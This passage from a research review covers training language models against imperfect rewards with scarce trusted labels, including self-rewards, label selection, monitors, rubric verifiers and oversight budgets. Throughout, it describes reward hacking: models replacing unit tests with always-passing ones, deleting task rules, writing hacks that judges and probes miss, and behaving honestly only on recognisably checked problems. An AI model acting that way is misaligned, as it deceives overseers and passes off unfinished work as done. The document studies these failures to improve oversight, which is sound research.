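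*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this loop in three Qwen3 models. The models' scores on mathematics problems rose and then dropped sharply, and their majority answers had been getting less accurate before the drop. When the researchers removed the problems on which the majority was wrong, training remained stable.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models could improve with self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where they had strong prior training, but Llama models generally couldn't. A Llama model succeeded after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning, and additional training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

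Voting is also safer when the voters are separate from the policy. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model checked each step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdicts were used to train a reward model. The votes were cast before the policy's training began, so the policy couldn't change them. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against that reward model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the correct final answers. The reward model also scored the reasoning, whereas matching against an answer key rewards a right answer even when the steps are wrong. The policy still found ways to exploit the reward model, and the researchers had to fix them.

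#### TraPO: filtering with a small labelled set

Simply adding some correct answers to the training data doesn't help much. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems and got an average of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with self-generated rewards raised the average to at most 40.0%. The labels gave correct rewards on their own problems but didn't correct the wrong rewards on the unlabelled ones.

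TraPO uses the labelled problems to decide which unlabelled problems to trust. It records the policy's pass rate on each problem in every epoch. For unlabelled problems, the pass rate is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. It then compares each unlabelled problem's sequence of pass rates with the average sequence for trusted problems, and trains on the problem only if the two are similar enough. If the trusted average rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, a problem that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, while one that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.73.

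| Training data | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched a policy trained on 45,000 labels. The abstract describes TraPO as better on all benchmarks, but the fully labelled policy scored higher on two, AIME 2024 and AMC. The comparison is also a fairly weak test, because going from 4,000 to 45,000 labels without TraPO added only 2.4 points.

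The filter could fail if the policy grows more confident in a wrong answer at the same pace as it learns the right ones, since both produce rising agreement. In these experiments, this didn't happen often enough to make it fail. The policy did far better on the unlabelled problems most similar to the labelled ones than on the least similar.

#### CARE: choosing which labels to buy

TraPO starts with a given set of labels. Wang and colleagues instead let the developer buy labels during training and asked which problems were worth the cost. Their measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, is the Euclidean distance between the advantages that the majority answer produces across a problem's attempts and those that the correct answer would produce.

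Suppose that five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. The gap depends on how many of the other three are correct.

| Correct attempts | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 |

If no attempt is correct, a label only stops the policy from learning the wrong answer. If three are correct, the label reverses every advantage, so the policy learns the right answer instead. If the majority is already correct, the gap is zero and the label adds nothing.

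The developer can't calculate the gap without the correct answer, so the method, called CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate it from information such as the lengths of the attempts, how the answers are distributed and the model's internal activations. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority answers that this classifier rates most likely to be right, and gives less weight to the less certain ones. The second predicts the gap for the remaining problems. The developer buys labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and CARE drops the rest. Each new label also becomes training data for the classifiers.

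The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. In the middle three rows, the developer bought labels for 20% of the problems.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote, no labels | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random labels, majority vote elsewhere | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Labels where the true gap was largest, majority vote elsewhere | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
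| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE recovered between 85% and 95% of the gap between the starting model and full labelling. Labelling a random fifth of the problems was no better overall than labelling none, and those runs still collapsed. CARE also beat the method that was given the true gaps. That method kept the majority answer on every unlabelled problem, even though many of those answers were wrong, whereas CARE dropped the problems it classed as unreliable. In the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, it dropped more than half.

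Wang and colleagues also trained policies on the purchased labels alone. When the labels were selected at random or by any of the three other rules they compared with CARE, this worked better than also training on majority answers for the remaining problems. If the developer can't tell which proxy rewards are wrong, it can be better to discard the proxy and train only on the trusted labels.

The 20% here isn't comparable with an audit rate, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem lets the developer grade every attempt at that problem, while an expert's critique of a story covers only that story.

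### Can retraining make the proxy worse?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) warn in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs lets the policy influence its future rewards as well as its current ones. Standard training accounts only for the current ones.

They calculated what a policy would maximise if its training took both effects into account. In the simplest case, an expert scores individual outputs and the reward model minimises its squared error. The *effective reward* for an output is then

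r − c(r − u)

where r is the reward model's score, u is the expert's score, and c measures how much learning from this output would shift the scores of the policy's outputs in general. Suppose that the reward model gives 0.9 to an output that deserves 0.3. If c is 0.5, the effective reward is 0.6. If c is 1, it is 0.3, exactly what the output deserves. Standard training uses 0.9, so the policy produces more such outputs, and they fill the next training set.

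Fresh expert labels should then correct the reward model. But if the model is too simple to represent the expert's judgement, it can't fit the new labels properly, and retraining it on a skewed set of outputs may reinforce its errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this feedback loop *alignment collapse*. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model had too little capacity.

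The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds the missing term to the policy's training as a penalty. Calculating the term exactly would mean inverting a very large matrix, so the method approximates it using how individual training examples change the reward model. The penalty prevented collapse in simulations, and on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it led to better responses than standard retraining.

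The theory assumes that retraining the reward model always leads to a single best solution, which large neural networks generally don't have. The remedy also relies on accurate labels. If the expert mistakenly gave the output above a score of 1, its effective reward would be 0.95, so training would further push the policy toward outputs that fool the expert.

Other experiments are more reassuring. Over-optimisation became milder with each round in Wolf and colleagues' study, and Ye and Benton's fine-tuned proxies also improved with retraining. Wolf and colleagues recommend keeping old labels in the training set, which should also limit the policy's influence because its latest outputs then make up only part of the data.

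### Fresh labels or a fixed set?

A fixed trusted set is easier to organise because the experts finish their work before training starts, so the run never has to pause for them. It is enough for TraPO because an answer key can grade attempts the policy hasn't made yet. A fixed set can also show a developer when to stop optimising against the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that generate n outputs and return the one with the highest proxy score. It proved that, under common conditions, the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n increases. With a set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores, the developer can estimate the best n without changing the proxy.

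Even here, a small fixed set contains little information about the outputs that matter most. With an n of 1,000, the system typically returns an output from about the top 0.1% by proxy score. A random sample of 200 labelled outputs has about a one in five chance of including any from that range. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the policy can move to outputs that the starting model would almost never produce.

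Ye and Benton tested the difference by using the fine-tuned proxy from each successive round to train a new policy from the beginning. The first-round proxy, which was fine-tuned only on graded outputs from the starting model, failed to recover the full performance gap. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered it. They were also fine-tuned on more gradings in total, which may explain part of the difference. But all three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting model's, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps, when the new policy was writing the kind of stories that only their training data included.

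## What if the trusted check is flawed, or the policy can tell when it applies?

If a policy can tell in advance which outputs will get the trusted check, it can learn to do good work on those and optimize the proxy on the rest. Giving the checks more weight won't prevent this. Errors in the check do less damage if they are random. In one set of experiments, a monitor that was wrong at random 30% of the time limited hacking at least as well as real monitors that had measured at least as accurate before training.

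### When checks fall only on recognisable cases

Suppose a developer has full test suites for only 10% of the coding problems, and those problems all come from one contest website with a distinctive format. The full suite sets the reward on the contest problems, and the short suite sets it on the others. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time on either kind of problem. A hack always passes the short suite and never passes the full one.

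Let w be the contest problems' share of the total training weight. The table gives the average training reward for three policies.

| Policy | w = 10% | w = 50% | w = 90% | Programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Hacks everywhere | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Honest on contest problems, hacks elsewhere | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 4% |

The split policy earns 1 − 0.6w, which is more than 0.4 for any w below 1. A policy that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart would be limited to the first two rows, and honesty would earn more once w passed 60%. GRPO sharpens the separation because rewards on contest problems never enter the advantages on other problems.

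The developer may not notice. On the contest problems, 40% of programs are correct, exactly as they would be under an honest policy.

The cue could be much subtler than a website's format. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

A network uses the same parameters for both kinds of problem, so honest behaviour learned on the contest problems may carry over to the others, at least for a while.

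### The gridworld experiment

*Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a small experiment on this problem. An agent on a five-by-five grid should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The episode ends when it reaches either one, or after 32 steps. At the start, the diamond's square and the ghost's square each receive an oversight mark with probability p, and the agent can see these marks. If the agent reaches a marked square, the developer learns whether it held the diamond or the ghost, but if it reaches an unmarked one, the developer learns only that it reached one of the two.

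Cloud's team compared three ways of training:

- *Naive training* uses every episode. Reaching a marked ghost earns −1, and reaching anything else earns +1.
- *Data filtering* discards episodes that end on an unmarked square. In the rest, the diamond earns +1 and the ghost −1.
- *Gradient routing* gives +1 for reaching either square and uses the labels only to decide which part of the network learns. The network has a diamond module and a ghost module, with a gate that mixes them. A marked diamond updates only the diamond module, a marked ghost updates only the ghost module, and other episodes update both. After training, the developer switches off the ghost module.

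The naive policy learned to avoid marked ghosts and to walk to unmarked ones whenever they were closer than the diamond. At an oversight level of 10%, 90% of ghosts have no mark, and the ghost is closer a little under half the time, so about four episodes in ten should end at the ghost. The policy trained with data filtering failed to learn the right behaviour at any oversight level below 40%, however long training lasted. One likely reason is that at 10% oversight, neither square has a mark in 81% of grids. In those grids, the filter keeps only the episodes in which the agent reached neither the diamond nor the ghost.

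Gradient routing learned something useful with 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. That comparison makes the other methods look better than they were. They still did badly on test grids without marks, so much of their improvement at higher levels of oversight came from grids in which more squares had marks.

A LessWrong post from April 2026, *Interpreting Gradient Routing’s Scalable Oversight Experiment*, disputes how much of this advantage is due to the routing. In its replication, the naive policy's true score rose at first, then fell as the policy learned to exploit the unmarked squares. When stopped near the peak, naive training did about as well as gradient routing. At 1% oversight, training on half of the labelled episodes and using the other half to choose a checkpoint near the peak did slightly worse than gradient routing, whose own peak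 was higher.

So good behaviour did carry over to unmarked squares, but only for a while. Early stopping also needs held-out episodes that resemble the unchecked ones, as the post acknowledges. Episodes in which the policy sees a mark reveal little about how it behaves without one.

The post also questions whether the experiment is comparable with other work on scalable oversight. Many researchers now use that term for methods that help people judge harder work, such as debates between models. In the gridworld, the developer already has some perfect labels, which makes the experiment closer to the semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. The original comparison didn't include an obvious competitor, a reward model that learns from the labelled episodes and scores the rest.

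### Routing in language models

The closest thing to a reply is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a test on language models whose co-authors include Cloud and Alexander Turner, another of the method's inventors. They trained Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, where the model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught only the replaced tests.

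When the researchers penalised flagged outputs, the policy stopped replacing tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of outputs. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. This is the two-region problem again, with the checks covering one kind of hack instead of one kind of problem.

Their alternative adds two small sets of parameters to the model. Outputs that a monitor flags update only the set that the developer will later delete, while other outputs update both. The monitor never lowers a reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for switching to hacks that the monitor misses. During training, the policy replaced the tests in up to 38% of outputs. After the deletion, 1.6% of outputs were hacks of any kind, compared with 4.7% before training, and the policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

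The other hacks barely appeared during training, probably because replacing the tests already earned the full reward. Letting the policy keep a known hack therefore removed its incentive to find unknown ones. In other environments, the policy used undetected hacks during training, but the deletion still removed most of them.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, with labels on a random fifth of the hacks. When instructed to hack, the fine-tuned model never did, while the untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on about 30% of tasks. Each method was run only once, and the differences were unclear without the instruction.

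The method often left the policy worse at the task than penalties did, and it can fail when undetected hacks have little in common with detected ones. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half of the prompts allowed hacks, a simpler technique called *inoculation prompting* matched it. Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. The researchers deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

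### How accurate does the check have to be?

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times per setting in the LeetCode environment that Li and colleagues later used for audits. A program gets 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. A monitor checks every output, and any output it flags loses 3 points. To isolate the effect of random mistakes, the researchers randomly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of a set of perfect labels.

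With 90% accuracy, a hack loses its 3 points nine times in ten, so it earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, about the rate when hacking usually took off, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term is the cost of false alarms. More generally, let s be the success rate of honest attempts and J the monitor's Youden's index, here the rate at which it flags hacks minus the rate at which it flags other outputs. If the developer applies the monitor to a random fraction p of all outputs, honest work pays better when

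pJ > 1 − s

With a perfect monitor, this reduces to the earlier condition for random checks. A check that is right 90% of the time has a J of 0.8, so using it on every output deters hacking as much as using a perfect check on 80% of outputs.

| Accuracy of the check | J | Honest success rate needed if every output gets the check | Share of outputs to check if honest attempts succeed half of the time |
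|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | Any above 0% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 0.8 | More than 20% | More than 63% |
| 70% | 0.4 | More than 60% | No share is enough |
| 50% | 0 | None is enough | No share is enough |

In the experiments, more accurate random monitors led to less hacking and better programs, as the condition suggests. Wong and colleagues also tried a language-model judge and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Before training, both were at least as accurate as some of the random monitors, but they did no better and often did worse, because the policies learned to write hacks that the judge and probe missed.

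A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well policies trained with it would perform. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set of examples, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the less capable Qwen3 235B.

Mixing in enough easier problems to raise the starting success rate from 20% to 49% also reduced the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack, from 100% to 60%. This fits the role of s in the condition.

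Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but they also made the monitor's flaws matter more. With double the penalty weight and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only incorrect programs.

### Penalise flagged outputs or discard them?

A developer can also exclude flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. The four programs from the first example show the difference. The advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

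| What the monitor does | A (correct) | B (hack) | C and D (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Flags B, and the developer sets its reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Flags B, and the developer discards it | +0.67 | None | −0.33 |
| Wrongly flags A, and the developer sets its reward to 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrongly flags A, and the developer discards it | None | +0.67 | −0.33 |

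Penalizing a hack that the monitor catches makes that hack less likely, while discarding it only keeps training from reinforcing it. If the monitor flags correct work by mistake, a penalty teaches the policy to avoid correct work, while discarding loses one correct example. With either method, a hack that the monitor misses gets a larger advantage than it would have without the monitor.

An earlier version of the work by Wong's team, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared discarding outputs with penalising them, using three runs per setting. With perfect labels, both approaches nearly eliminated hacking. Flawed monitors produced the expected trade-off. Hacking broke out in four of the runs that discarded outputs and in one that penalised them, but discarding left coding accuracy about 2.3 percentage points higher at the same monitor accuracy. In the larger benchmark,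 discarding had no advantage with judges, and the researchers recommend it only with probes.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A check can also reward the wrong thing even when it applies its rules correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. A language model verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three frontier models served as a stronger reference.

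A more accurate verifier helped a lot. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, the three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, they rejected 15% to 21% throughout.

But the rubric was incomplete. The reference models compared answers from the starting model and the policy trained with the stronger verifier. With the rubric, they chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the starting model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher than the starting model's for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and nearly one point lower for factual accuracy.

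About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. If the trusted check is a strong model with such a rubric, even a trusted fraction of 100% will push the policy towards long answers with more mistakes. The evidence is limited because all the judges were language models and each setting was run only once.

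### Experts make mistakes too

Human experts don't need a written rubric, but they disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) collected expert labels of the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that people match those labels 77% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of their reference models with human graders on medical and scientific answers. The models scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, roughly the same as human graders score with each other on similar tasks.

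Suppose an expert who is right 77% of the time audits 1,000 accepted outputs, 100 of which are hacks. The expert flags 77 hacks and 207 correct outputs, so nearly three-quarters of the penalties fall on correct work. The expert's J is 0.54, so even auditing every output deters hacking only if honest attempts succeed more than 46% of the time. Choosing between research proposals is unusually hard, and an engineer looking for bugs should do better than 77%.

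The same labels are more useful for measurement. The expert flags 28.4% of the outputs. If the developer knows the expert's error rate, the earlier correction recovers the true hack rate, (28.4% − 23%)/0.54 = 10%. To find the individual hacks, the developer could ask a second expert to review the 284 flagged outputs. If the second expert's mistakes are independent of the first's, both will flag about 59 hacks and 48 correct outputs. If both experts misunderstand the task in the same way, the second review adds nothing.

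### Making checks harder to predict

Choosing checks at random helps only if the policy can't see the choice. The marks in the gridworld were random, but the policy exploited them because they were visible. Cloud's team also trained a comparison policy only on a random share of episodes, labelled regardless of where they ended. With 10% of episodes labelled, this policy learned to head for the diamond almost every time. It needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but eventually surpassed it. The safest procedure is therefore to wait until the policy has written its outputs before choosing which to check. A developer whose full test suites all cover contest problems can't do this, but could write full suites for a random sample of the other problems.

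*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach of telling the model during training how strong the evaluation is. The hope is that the model will learn what changes under stricter evaluation and generalise to standards stricter than any it trained on. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

Varying the checks can also make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes dropping a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to satisfy the remaining criteria. Dropout can't add a criterion that the full rubric lacks, and if all criteria have equal weight, it doesn't change an answer's average score.

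Using several judges adds less variety than it seems to. In Wong and colleagues' runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as their strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

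The evidence is better for checks that play no part in the reward. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward kept rising. But the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. Like the training reward, HealthBench gives most of its weight to what an answer should contain, so it misses much the same problems. A held-out check therefore has to be a different kind of measurement from the training reward.

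The sample can be small if the problem is severe. In the contest example, the developer could run full checks on ten ordinary problems. An honest policy would fail all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while the split policy would always fail all ten.

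## How should an oversight budget be divided?

A developer does best to buy many cheap labels with a small budget, a mixture of cheap and reliable labels with a medium one, and only reliable labels with a large one. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found this pattern in text classifiers that learn from a fixed set of labels. A developer who trains a policy against an exploitable proxy also has to pay for repairs to the proxy and for random checks that show whether hacking has begun.

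### Accuracy for the money

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on AI outputs that no human could ever understand. He considers it more central that people could judge any single output given enough time, but the AI produces far too many to judge them all that carefully. The developer must therefore decide how much to spend on each output, and a better oversight method gives more accurate judgements for the same money.

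Suppose again that a policy writes 10,000 programs, the short test suite accepts 4,000 of them, and 400 of those are hacks. The developer has $10,000 and an engineer costs $60 an hour, so the budget pays for 167 hours, enough to review 1,000 accepted programs for ten minutes each or all 4,000 for two and a half minutes each. If the longer review is always right, reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen programs catches about 100 hacks. The shorter review catches more if it recognises over a quarter of the hacks, though it will probably flag some correct programs too. To choose a review length, the developer needs to know how accuracy changes with time. Shlegeris calls for research on that relationship, for example in searching code for backdoors.

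He also expects the best balance to change as models improve. If larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do today and spend far more on each. Mallen and Belrose published experiments on this trade-off three months later.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

Mallen and Belrose turned standard language tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer about a passage is right. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The dollar amounts only show relative cost, since the labels they had in mind would cost much more.

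The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B after it was fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. The student model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct labels for different examples. Each stage ended when results on held-out examples stopped improving, and the labels for those examples counted towards the budget. The table shows the best split at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

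| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | About 47% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | About 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best purchase was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. The budgets at which the best mix changes depend on the tasks. In an average over five tasks, weak labels were no longer worth buying by $1,024.

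Mallen and Belrose call the three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant. At first, weak labels are cheap and right often enough to move the model in the right direction. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, spending more on them adds little, so correct labels become the better purchase. When the budget can buy enough correct labels to bring training close to convergence on their own, adding weak labels no longer helps.

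The earlier example of two averages shows why the best split moves. In it, grades have a standard deviation of one point and the automatic grader has a bias, b, of 0.1. If the developer buys t expert grades and n automatic ones and weights them in the best way, the reciprocal of the squared error is

t + n/(1 + b²n)

The first automatic grade adds almost as much as an expert grade. After 216 of them, one more adds only 0.1. If an expert grade costs $1 and an automatic one $0.10, that is exactly what the same ten cents would add if spent on the expert. The developer should therefore spend the first $22 on automatic grades and the rest on expert ones. In general, the number of automatic grades to buy is

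(√r − 1)/b²

where r is how many times more an expert grade costs. Halving the bias quadruples this number. Similarly, when Mallen and Belrose took weak labels from a better model with 4 billion parameters, weak labels alone did better and the mixed regime became less pronounced.

Real prices can be much further apart. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts human labels at $0.50 to $1 each and cheap synthetic ones at about $0.001. With a price ratio of 1,000, the formula allocates about $3 to automatic grades, which buys about 3,060 of them. A developer can then afford every proxy label worth having and spend nearly all of the budget on trusted labels.

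Larger models seem to need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, either 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but neither number did so reliably for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. These results fit what Shlegeris expected, but Mallen and Belrose call them weak evidence, partly because they couldn't train GPT-4o-mini in the same way as the other models.

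The experiments date from October 2024 and use models that are several generations old. The price of a weak label also excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model. More importantly for reinforcement learning, the weak labels were fixed, so training couldn't steer the model toward cases where they would be wrong.

Later studies suggest that the exact split often matters little, but that cheap data can stop being useful. Wang, Verma and colleagues divided budgets of up to 15,000 examples between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits gave at least 90% of the best score, and good splits for small models usually remained good for larger ones. The 90% threshold is generous, since a split that gave 72% accuracy would meet it if the best split gave 80%. The main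 analysis also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were erratic, and most budgets for expert checks are smaller than that.

*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) found a pattern closer to that of Mallen and Belrose. When a classifier of African-language news also trained on articles in other African languages, the first 25 to 100 labels in the target language worked as well as several times as many without those articles. Beyond a few hundred target labels, the extra articles lowered accuracy. This may have happened so soon because the classifier gave all articles equal weight.

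### Which examples should people label?

A developer can also get more from a fixed number of human labels by choosing which examples receive them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this gave results comparable to full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the labels. Their data were pairs of responses, and each label named the better one:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. Where it strongly prefers the response that GPT-4o chose, the label is probably right. Where it prefers the other response, the label is probably wrong.
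3. The method reverses the labels with which the reward model disagrees most strongly. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels that look safest. The process then repeats.

On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These small fractions still require thousands of labels, since 6% of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs is nearly 10,000.

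The human labels added almost nothing without repetition and the filtering of doubtful labels. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF. The same amount of human labelling without those two steps reached 75.8%, compared with 75.7% for no human labels. Repeating each label four times worked better than using it once or eight times, so the best trusted weight was again between the extremes. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it as human labels accumulate.

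The comparison by Xu and colleagues probably overstates how well the method works. Both datasets contain many human mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions (25% in one dataset and 20% in the other), and treated the result as the correct human labels. The method also uses a reward model to find errors, so it should do well when another reward model has helped define what counts as an error.

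*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on the hardest, easiest and middling 10% of problems with a random 10%. Hard problems did best because they more often produced groups of sampled answers with both successes and failures, which the training algorithm, GRPO, needs in order to learn. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 34% of training steps on hard problems had such a mixture, compared with 4% on easy ones. But hard problems sometimes beat random ones by only a tiny margin.

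The method also saves fewer labels than the paper's title suggests. To find the hardest tenth of the problems, Pikus and colleagues graded several attempts at every problem, which requires having all the answers. A developer without those answers would have to guess which problems are hard, for example from how much the policy's attempts disagree.

Mallen and Belrose trained a model on weak labels, then bought correct labels for the examples it was most uncertain about, those to which it gave a probability closest to 50%. This helped only at the lower end of the mixed regime, and the labellers had to wait until the first stage of training had finished. Adding two weakly labelled examples to the prompt was simpler and helped more, raising accuracy at the $65 budget from 70% to 75%.

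| Study and setting | Share with trusted labels | Gain or accuracy with chosen examples | With random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 6% of pairs | 14.9-point gain | About a 1-point gain |
| Pikus and colleagues, Qwen3-14B on GSM8K | 10% of problems | 39.4-point gain | 34.9-point gain |
| Pikus and colleagues, Phi-4 on GSM8K | 10% of problems | 37.3-point gain | 36.2-point gain |
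| Pikus and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 10% of problems | 40.3-point gain | 39.4-point gain |
| Mallen and Belrose, $257 budget | 10% of labels | 79% accuracy | 77% accuracy |

Ye and Benton found that how they selected outputs for expert critique made no difference. Two grading prompts written from the same critiques differed more in quality than prompts written from differently selected critiques. One possible explanation for the mixed results is that selection helps when a label corrects a specific error that would otherwise enter training, as in CARE and the method of Xu and colleagues, but almost any sample may do when the labels are used to teach a grader a general standard.

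Savings also shrink when the developer wants a guarantee about the finished labels. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends a model's least certain cases to experts until the remaining error is acceptably low. On news articles labelled for media bias, this saved only 14% of the expert labels with a GPT model and 8% with Claude, at an error rate of about 4%. Learning which of the two models to trust on each article raised the saving to 42%.

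### A budget for 10,000 outputs

The $10,000 from the first example pays for 1,000 ten-minute checks at $10 each. (Running the short test suite on every program might cost another $10 in total.) If a reliable check cost only $1, the developer could check all 10,000 programs and would have nothing to divide. At $10, one reasonable starting point is this:

| Use | Trusted checks | Cost | What it provides |
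|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that change rewards | 400 | $4,000 | Covers 10% of accepted programs |
| Repairs to the test suite | 200 | $3,000, including $1,000 for writing tests | About 20 examples of hacks, if 10% of accepted programs are hacks |
| Random sample for measurement | 300 | $3,000 | The average hack rate to within about 3.4 percentage points |

The 400 audits may be too few. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode environment, auditing 10% of accepted outputs stopped hacking only when each correction had extra weight. Auditing 20% worked without the extra weight, but would take 800 of the 1,000 checks here.

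Some evidence suggests that verifying a small share of responses can be enough. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic with an exploitable reward model. Training on the proxy alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%, but with 5% of responses verified, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with all of them verified. The method predicts each response's outcome and corrects the prediction using inverse-propensity weighting. This weighting magnifies prediction errors, so better predictions help. However, arithmetic is unusually easy to verify.

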